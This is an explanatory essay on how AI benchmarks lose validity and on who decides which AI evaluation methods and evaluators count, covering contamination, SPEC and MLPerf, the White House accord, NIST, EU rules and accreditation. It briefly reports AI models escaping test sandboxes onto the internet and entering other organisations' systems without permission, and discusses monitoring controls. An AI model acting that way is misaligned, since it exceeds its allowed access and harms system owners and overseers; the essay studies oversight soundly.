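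During the period of double reporting, buyers could compare how the same machines did on both collections, much as researchers could compare two reading tests in NAEP's 1988 experiment. SPEC offered no formula for converting results because the programs had changed.

Outsiders can propose programs for a new collection through SPEC's search programmes. A submitter provides the source code and realistic input data, then helps SPEC's members make the program run on different kinds of machine. SPEC pays submitters as their programs pass successive stages. The members who make the final choice include companies that sell processors, but these companies compete with each other and have good reason to object to a program that favours a rival.

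SPEC also reviews results before publishing them and can reject them later. In 2024 it marked more than 2,600 results as non-compliant because an Intel compiler, the software that translates source code into processor instructions, included an optimization that sped up one test program using advance knowledge of that program. The creators of an AI benchmark usually have no such control, because model developers publish their scores themselves.

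MLCommons, another industry consortium, runs MLPerf, which measures how fast computers train and run AI models. It publishes results in regular rounds and can change the tests between them. In 2025 it replaced two of its training tests, based on the older models GPT-3 and BERT, with tests based on versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The old tests still separated fast machines from slow ones, but they no longer resembled the training that customers were doing.

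Speed benchmarks are easier to maintain than capability benchmarks because speed has no maximum score. SPEC could leave its main collection in place for years. A benchmark of AI capability might need new questions every few months, and some already get them. MathArena's ArXivMath benchmark draws problems each month from newly published mathematics papers. Anthropic used the 49 problems for June 2026, but its training data also ran to June, so it could not rule out contamination. Small monthly sets also make scores less precise. On 49 questions, a system with a true success rate of 90% would typically score about 4 points too high or too low by chance. One month's problems may also be harder than the next month's.

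### Open questions and secret questions

Keeping questions secret slows contamination, but it also prevents the kind of checking that exposed faults in SWE-bench Verified. Anyone could look up the task that required "get_annotation" and confirm the problem. If the tasks had been secret, outsiders would have seen only that the best systems had stopped improving.

A system can find answers to public benchmark questions during the test as well as in training. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions, and some websites discuss them. When Anthropic lets a system search the web during this benchmark, it blocks the websites it knows discuss the questions. It also has another model read the transcripts and marks an answer wrong if the system appears to have found it on such a site.

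Relying on secret questions means trusting whoever holds them. Epoch AI kept most of the problems in its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath from the public, but in January 2025 it acknowledged that OpenAI had funded the work and had access to many of the problems and solutions. OpenAI may never have misused them, but other developers had no way to check. Questions also become less secret with use, because many leading systems run only on their developers' computers and an evaluator has to send the questions there to test them.

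Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a benchmark's validity as something that progress in AI uses up. In their model, a question contributes most when its difficulty matches the ability of the best systems. Exposure, which includes leaks and tuning to the test, reduces its contribution:

validity = sum over all questions of [weight × match × (1 − exposure)]

random error in scores = initial error ÷ validity

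Consider an invented benchmark with four equally weighted questions, whose difficulties are 20, 40, 60 and 80. Suppose the match is 1 when difficulty equals capability and falls steadily to 0 at a distance of 40, and that the initial error is 4 points:

| Best systems' capability | Exposure | Useful contribution of each question | Validity | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | none | 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 | 2.0 | 2 points |
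| 80 | none | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 2.7 points |
| 100 | none | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 points |
| 100 | half | 0, 0, 0, 0.25 | 0.25 | 16 points |

The benchmark gets worse at separating the best systems even though its questions haven't changed. By the third row, only the hardest question still helps. The model treats consistent bias separately from random error. For example, if one developer's system has memorised answers and another's hasn't, repeating the test won't remove the advantage.

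Esposito and Zhang also argue that replacements become steadily more expensive, because few people can write questions hard enough for the best systems. Whoever pays for a good benchmark receives only part of its value to society, so private companies will spend too little on it. They assume the rising cost in their model. The evidence on the price of expert work comes from micro1, a platform that supplies such experts and would benefit from more demand for them. Checking questions, at least, seems to be getting easier, since AI agents did much of the work in OpenAI's second audit.

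As a compromise, they propose keeping the questions private but publishing the procedures, under independent governance and with steady public or quasi-public funding. A maintainer could disclose who wrote the questions, how reviewers checked them and how many errors they found, while showing the questions only to independent inspectors. MLCommons does part of this with AILuminate, a safety benchmark with hidden test prompts and a separate practice set.

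OpenAI had described a careful review process for SWE-bench Verified, with three reviewers per task, yet many faults remained. To find such faults, inspectors would need to see the questions and the systems' failed answers as well as the published procedures. A maintainer could also publish each batch of questions when retiring it, so outsiders could check old results without spoiling the current test.

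### When a rule refers to a retired benchmark

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not name any particular benchmark. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems. Under Article 51, benchmarks can help determine whether a general-purpose model has capabilities that create "systemic risk", and the Commission can supplement them as technology changes. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art.

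These provisions still work if a benchmark becomes useless, because developers can move to a better one. But developers are also less certain which results will count. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office publish a list of deprecated benchmarks and require developers to update their documents after a notice. They read Article 15 as a mandate to manage evaluations, which is generous, since the article refers to encouraging benchmarks. Developers could at least see from a public list, whichever body published it, which methods were no longer state of the art.

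Naming a benchmark makes a rule clearer until the benchmark becomes too easy. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any system that scores at least 60% on a particular hacking test. A few years later, ordinary AI office assistants score 90%. If the regulator keeps the test, the rule covers almost every system and no longer picks out the dangerous ones. If it drops the test without replacing it, there is no rule. If it switches to a harder test without adjusting the 60% threshold, it unintentionally loosens the rule.

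A company wants a high score to advertise but a low one on a test that could trigger costly safeguards. It therefore has little reason to fix such a test when it rejects correct solutions, because the error makes its system look safer. Contamination makes the system look more dangerous and may cause a false alarm. A regulator should therefore look for different faults in a danger test than a customer would in a ranking.

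In September 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are sensible, but they allowed the company to discount a result that pointed to danger. The commentator Zvi had complained about an earlier model, in *Claude Opus 5*, that the company's autonomy tests were "fully saturated" and that it was relying on "vibes". When Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 on automated AI research, it drew on a comparison with its own staff, internal measures and outside testing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

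In banking, a trading desk whose model fails its tests has to use the standardised approach until the model passes again. An AI policy could similarly apply the stricter safeguards whenever a danger test stops giving conclusive results, until the developer has a replacement that outsiders have checked. This would sometimes mean unnecessary safeguards for a harmless system, but it would give the developer a reason to prepare the next test before the current one stopped working.

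## Who decides which AI evaluation methods count?

When a developer's safety test stops working, the developer can look for a replacement that outsiders have checked, but someone has to decide which outsiders and which tests are good enough. The EPA does this for air monitors by approving instruments and publishing a list. For AI, governments, developers, evaluators and insurers have each set up arrangements for making some of these decisions. These arrangements differ in whether they approve methods or evaluators, what evidence they require, who keeps the list, and how methods are removed from it.

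### The White House accord

The main American arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It concerns "frontier" models, the most capable AI systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should establish:

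- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including whether it hacks other systems;
- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three.

Under the accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". The four clauses name no test and set no pass mark. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess the controls, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, but anyone can see these gaps in the accord.

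"As intended" is a weak requirement because the company decides what it intends. Suppose company A wants its monitoring software to catch 80% of a model's attempts to reach forbidden systems, and company B wants to catch 99%. An auditor stages 200 attempts at each. Company A's software catches 164 (82%) and company B's catches 190 (95%). An auditor who followed the accord's wording exactly would report that A's software is operating as intended and B's isn't, although A's missed 36 attempts and B's missed only 10.

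Common minimum standards would solve this problem. According to Stan, the White House published a timetable on 3 December, after the companies met its AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and aim for its board committee to hold the first review. The timetable gives no date for the auditors to finish.

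The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards have to exist. An auditor hired that early may be asked to help write them, and would then be judging its own work. Desai warns about firms that audit controls they helped design. Because the standards are internal, the six companies could also end up with six different sets. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings could eventually produce a common standard, but the companies under evaluation would own it.

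Critics dislike that arrangement most. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as saying that the company leaders drafted the principles themselves. *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society welcomed the pledge but said it lacks independence because the companies also hire the auditor. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, defended the pledge as better than an international agreement, which he doesn't expect to happen. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) also considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation.

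Nobody has announced a penalty for breaking the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors but left out the Federal Trade Commission. That omission matters because the commission can sue companies for deceiving their customers, which might include advertising an audit they hadn't had. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

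### The federal testing centre

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a US government body, could supply the missing methods. It is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department, and tests advanced AI models for safety and capabilities. Until this autumn it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The centre has published draft voluntary guidance on method, called AI 800-2, which covers benchmarks that software can run and mark automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

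NIST's *New Report* introduces a companion report, AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmark results. These statistics matter when a score has consequences. A system that gets 80% on 200 questions could easily score anywhere between 72% and 88% on another 200 of the same kind, just because the questions are different. If the pass mark is 75%, two honest evaluators who draw their questions from the same pool may reach opposite verdicts.

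NIST also offers shared tests through its AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme launched in July (Defense One, 2026). The programme gives developers "blind" data, which their models haven't seen, and scores everyone with the same measures. The blind data resemble the proficiency samples that laboratories receive. The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme won't yet help anyone judge whether a model is dangerous.

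None of this work amounts to approval of a method or an evaluator. Developers can ignore the guidance, and if NIST drops a method from a later edition, that does not change whether it is lawful to use. The centre's influence depends on people trusting its judgement, and that trust is under strain.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a 12 October report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cites two former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

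Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both would help the centre, which has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April a new director lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

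The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. This may harm a shared standard more than the change in reporting lines does. Public comparison data exposed the T640 air monitor's bias, but if the centre tests a model and publishes nothing, a private auditor can't compare its own results with the government's, and neither can find out that its method is wrong.

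### Evaluators in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's requirements that providers of the most capable general-purpose models evaluate them and reduce their risks. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drew up in 2025. Developers who sign it promise to have "adequately qualified" independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own testing. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty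 when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Developers who don't sign, as Meta chose not to in 2025, must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

Much therefore depends on who counts as qualified and independent. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, is working on a system for scoring evaluators on both. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an online workshop of 15 July 2026, where experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal. Under the proposal, evaluators should know the risk area they are testing, such as biology or computer security, have the skills to test a model, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants broadly liked the proposal but asked for clearer criteria, especially on financial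 and managerial independence. The AI Office says its views may change as the field develops.

If each quality gets its own score, the AI Office has to decide how to combine them. Suppose a university team gets 6 out of 10 for qualification and 7 for independence, while a specialist firm gets 10 and 3 because one developer provides most of its income. Both average 6.5. If the AI Office used the average, the firm's expertise would make up for its dependence on the company it was judging. If it required at least 5 on each, only the university team would qualify. The second rule seems better, because an expert whose income depends on the developer may report bad news less often than a mediocre evaluator whose income doesn't.

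But strict scoring makes the Code's second exception easier to use. If only a handful of evaluators qualify and all are busy, a developer can truthfully say that it searched and found nobody. Raising the threshold could then reduce the number of outside evaluations instead of improving their quality. The AI Office would need to watch how often developers use the exception, and perhaps require them to show which evaluators they turned down.

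Under this system, evaluators are judged but choose their own methods. In the EU, methods themselves can instead get legal standing through a harmonised standard. The Commission asks the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write one. Committees of national delegates, many of them from industry, draft the text, and the national standards bodies vote on it. The Commission then checks the result against its request and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

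After publication, a developer that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities assume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The standard is voluntary, but a developer that uses another method has to argue that the method is good enough. In practice, most companies prefer the presumption.

This route includes a formal way to withdraw recognition. If a member state or the European Parliament thinks a harmonised standard falls short of what the law requires, it can object, and the Commission can withdraw or restrict the standard's reference. The standard can continue to exist, but following it no longer gives a company the presumption of conformity. The OECD treated its lethal-dose test in much the same way.

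Writing harmonised standards is slow. The Commission's original request for AI standards, in 2023, covered high-risk systems such as hiring software, not general-purpose models, and the committees missed their first deadlines. Benchmarks can stop being useful within months, so a harmonised standard that named one would probably be out of date by the time its reference was published. It would be more sensible to standardise things that last longer, such as what an evaluator must record and how to check a benchmark for errors.

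### Britain and the international network

Britain has treated the question as one of building an industry. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which it values at about £1 billion in 2024 and projects could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. "Assurance" here covers more than testing frontier models, including, for example, checking a bank's lending software for discrimination. Firms that only do third-party assurance are a fairly small part of this market.

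The roadmap considered raising quality by certifying or registering individual professionals, as many countries do with accountants, by certifying the process an assurance firm uses, or by accrediting the firm. It favoured starting with individual professionals, and planned a consortium to write a code of ethics and describe the skills these professionals need.

There are good practical reasons for that order. Certifying a process requires an agreed process to compare it with, and accrediting a firm requires a standard to assess it against, but AI has few of either. Training in statistics, computer security or handling conflicts of interest stays useful when the benchmarks change. However, certifying people does little to make evaluations comparable, because two auditors with the same certificate can still choose different tests.

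The British government wants an export industry as well as reliable audits, and the two aims can conflict if strict rules would reduce the number of firms. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, has since left office.

Government institutes from several countries, including Britain and the United States, work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 the network published a best-practice document on running evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). It is meant for evaluators who already have a test, and it does not cover how to build one or interpret the results. It also excludes red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model break its rules, and evaluations of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser.

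The document states these exclusions openly, but they are large. The incidents that preceded the White House accord mostly involved agents. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar accidents in testing. An auditor examining controls against that kind of behaviour will find little in the document written for that purpose.

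For agents, the network refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft and a protocol by METR, the American nonprofit that also tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. These documents explain how to choose the "scaffolding", the software that connects a model to its tools, and how to set up the "sandbox", the closed-off computer in which the model works. A group of governments thus recommends a private organisation's method to evaluators around the world, without a ring trial, a stated context of use or a plan for reviewing the recommendation. Nobody has to follow it, but many third-party methods will probably enter AI evaluation this way, because an auditor who is asked to justify a choice can cite the network's document.

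### Evaluators write their own rules

METR also helped found the AI Evaluator Forum, as did Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory. The Forum is a group of research organisations that evaluate other people's AI systems. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for a third-party evaluator's independence, its access to the system and the transparency of its work.

AEF-1 approves the conditions under which an evaluator uses a method, not the method itself. This is a sensible place to start, because a good test is of little use if the developer can hide the system's worst behaviour or stop the evaluator from publishing. A small nonprofit can also cite AEF-1 when a large company offers it poor terms. If every serious evaluator refuses weaker terms, a developer can't easily find one that will accept them.

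An evaluation could meet all of AEF-1's conditions and still use a contaminated benchmark. The organisations that wrote the standard must also follow it, which gives them a reason to define independence in a way that fits their own funding. This is why laboratories don't accredit themselves. Until somebody outside the Forum checks compliance, readers have to trust an evaluator's statement that it followed AEF-1.

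Some evaluators now work inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

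This kind of access could reveal much more than a benchmark score does. An evaluator who can read internal messages and watch a training run may learn that staff switched off a control for a week, which no test of the finished model would show. The evaluator may also see test results the company chose not to publish, and so be able to detect method shopping.

Anthropic compares its METR evaluators to bank examiners, but METR has only similar access, not similar authority. American bank examiners work for public agencies that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't refuse them entry. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, and Anthropic doesn't have to invite them back. An evaluator who depends on an invitation may hesitate to use a test that is certain to annoy the company. People who spend months in the same offices also tend to start seeing things the same way,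 which is partly why bank regulators rotate senior examiners.

Embedded evaluators also make it harder to compare the safety of different companies' systems. METR works in both companies and could run the same tests at each, if the agreed scopes allow it. But when two companies have different evaluators, with different access and scopes, a reader of two favourable reports can't tell which system is safer.

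### A certificate with quarterly retesting

AIUC-1 is closer to ordinary product certification. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that links certification with insurance, created it for AI agents that businesses buy. Desai describes a new joint offering with the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, that combines an AIUC-1 certificate with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm looks at how a company protects its customers' data. The joint offering adds technical tests of the agent, which are repeated every quarter under AIUC-1.

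Frequent retesting suits a product that changes often. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time and the test is sure to catch it, a quarterly test finds it after an average of six weeks and a yearly test after an average of six months. The benefit is smaller if developers change the model behind the agent every few weeks, because they will replace some versions before the next test. Repeating a test also gives the developer more chances to learn what it contains, so the retests would need new material.

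Insurance could make AIUC-1 stricter than other private schemes. A certifier whose certificate leads to insurance can lose money or its insurers when a certified agent does expensive damage, whereas credit rating agencies were paid in full before the mortgage securities they rated failed. This incentive works only for harms that lead customers to file claims, such as a support agent promising refunds it shouldn't. It does little about rare disasters that would bankrupt any insurer, which are the main reason for testing frontier models.

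### Few ways out

The arrangements give these answers to the four questions:

| Arrangement | Approves | Evidence | Who keeps the list | How a method leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | neither methods nor evaluators | not stated | nobody | no procedure |
| US testing centre | neither; it issues guidance | public comment on drafts | NIST, for the guidance | a new edition |
| EU evaluator scoring | evaluators | expertise and independence | AI Office, if it adopts the system | no procedure |
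| EU harmonised standards | methods, where a standard specifies them | committee agreement and a Commission check | European Commission | withdrawal of the reference |
| UK roadmap | individual professionals, in future | skills and ethics, still to be defined | nobody yet | no procedure |
| International network | neither; it recommends practices | agreement among institutes | the network | a new edition |
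| AEF-1 | conditions for an evaluation | the evaluator's own statement | AI Evaluator Forum | a new edition |
| Embedded evaluators | evaluators | the developer's judgement | each developer | the evaluator stops using it |
| AIUC-1 | AI agents | audit and repeated tests | AIUC | a new edition |

Only harmonised standards let an outsider force a decision to withdraw a method's legal standing. The other arrangements rely on the owner to notice a problem and issue a new text. None of the arrangements sets a review date for a benchmark that stops being useful within a year, or specifies what happens to earlier verdicts based on it.

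### Clearinghouses and licensed verifiers

The Federation of American Scientists has suggested a clearinghouse, one of several proposals that would fill some of these gaps. A clearinghouse normally collects and distributes information without licensing anyone. One for AI evaluation could record which version of a test an evaluator used and with what settings, what faults others had found in the test, and whether its creator had deprecated it. Auditors could then look up a benchmark before relying on it.

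A voluntary clearinghouse would be inexpensive, and nobody would have to decide which methods are best. It could also bring together results from different organisations, which Reuel and colleagues found are seldom available for the same model and benchmark. But developers have little reason to submit bad results, so the clearinghouse could fill up with flattering ones. Publishing detailed descriptions of dangerous-capability tests may also help developers train for the tests or help criminals learn what to try. The clearinghouse would therefore need a restricted section, and somebody would have to decide who may read it.

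A proposal that goes much further would let licensed private regulators choose the methods. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describe it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these firms but could choose which. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any whose clients did badly. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed a version in which developers certified by an approved private body would get some protection from lawsuits.

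This arrangement means officials don't have to keep up with every new test, but developers could choose the most lenient verifier, as issuers could with credit rating agencies before 2008. Legal protection for certified models would give developers more reason to do so. Suppose the protection is worth $50 million to a developer, and its model has a 60% chance of being certified by a strict verifier and a 90% chance with a lenient one. The lenient verifier is then worth $15 million more in expectation (0.3 × $50 million), so it could charge several million dollars extra and still win the contract.

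The government is supposed to stop this by watching outcomes. That works for frequent accidents, since a verifier with careless clients will soon have a bad record. But a catastrophe might happen only once in decades, and until it does, every verifier's record looks perfect. A public body could instead choose the verifier for each developer. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain new securities, but the final law ordered a study of the idea first, and issuers kept choosing their agencies. Removing the developer's choice would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, but verifiers could still compete on price and quality if the public body gave more work to those whose findings held up.

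Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) would give private verifiers a smaller role. For the models that define the frontier, it proposes mandatory government testing before release. Companies would still run their own tests and qualified third parties would still carry out assessments, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. Governments would build on existing industry practices but keep authority over the requirements. Microsoft was not among the accord's six signatories. It sells AI itself, and the strictest duties would fall on whichever company had the most advanced models.

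Government testers avoid the problem of who pays the auditor, but they need staff and money. The American centre has $10 million a year to examine companies that spend billions. Even with public testing, someone would still have to decide which third parties are "qualified".

### Should accreditation start now?

Accreditation would be the usual way to decide which evaluation methods count, and people who sell audits are among its keenest supporters. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality checks, with accreditation "where appropriate". Without these, she argues, two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by an auditor at the compliance firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible audit market protects the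 public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Both firms would probably gain from rules that favour established auditors, but the point about undercutting is sound. Thorough testing of a frontier model takes scarce experts and a lot of computing. If buyers can't distinguish a thorough audit from a superficial one, they will choose the superficial one because it is cheaper. Accreditation could at least exclude firms that don't do the work. Requiring accredited evaluators to test shared cases, as laboratories do, would also make their results easier to compare.

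The first argument against starting accreditation now is that, for most dangerous capabilities, nobody knows the right answer an evaluation should give. An accreditation body checks whether a laboratory can carry out a method correctly, which it can do for lead testing because chemists know how much lead is in the test sample. The international network hasn't agreed on how to interpret evaluation results, and even expert review didn't keep faulty tasks out of SWE-bench Verified. An assessor could confirm that an evaluator keeps good records and follows its own procedures, but a customer would read the certificate as proof that the evaluator can tell whether a model is dangerous.

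Accreditation costs favour larger firms. If accreditation cost an evaluator $300,000 a year, a firm with 30 clients would add $10,000 to each bill, while a university group with two would add $150,000. Some of the best methods come from small groups. Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent. At the start of 2003, almost three decades after the SEC began recognising rating agencies, it recognised only three. Desai acknowledges a related problem, that small developers might be unable to afford an expensive audit.

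Most of the people who know enough to write the criteria will also be judged by them. The AI Office chose the participants for its July workshop partly for their experience in evaluating general-purpose models. That was the right way to get informed comments, but it also meant that likely candidates helped shape the scoring. Developers can influence the criteria too, because they decide which evaluators get the access needed to build experience. A rule requiring three years of work on frontier models would let developers choose who qualified.

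Supporters of early accreditation can reply that methods may become entrenched even if accreditation waits. The six companies are to have auditors by the end of December, whatever the state of the science. Those auditors will pick methods, and the first reports will become examples for later ones. In a few years, the early choices may be as hard to replace as if a regulator had approved them. Criteria that are chosen deliberately, even poor ones, can at least be reviewed on a set date.

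The two sides agree on more than they seem to, because rules about conduct don't depend on the science. A firm that designed a company's controls shouldn't audit them, whether or not anyone knows how to measure a model's ability to hack. Publishing an audit's scope, disclosing who paid for it and protecting the auditor's right to report bad news don't depend on that knowledge either, so regulators could require all of this in January. It is harder to justify formally recognizing an evaluator as competent to judge dangerous capabilities until several evaluators have tested the same systems and shown how closely they agree. Reuel and colleagues found frequent disagreement even on ordinary benchmarks, most of which test something far simpler than whether an agent could escape its sandbox.
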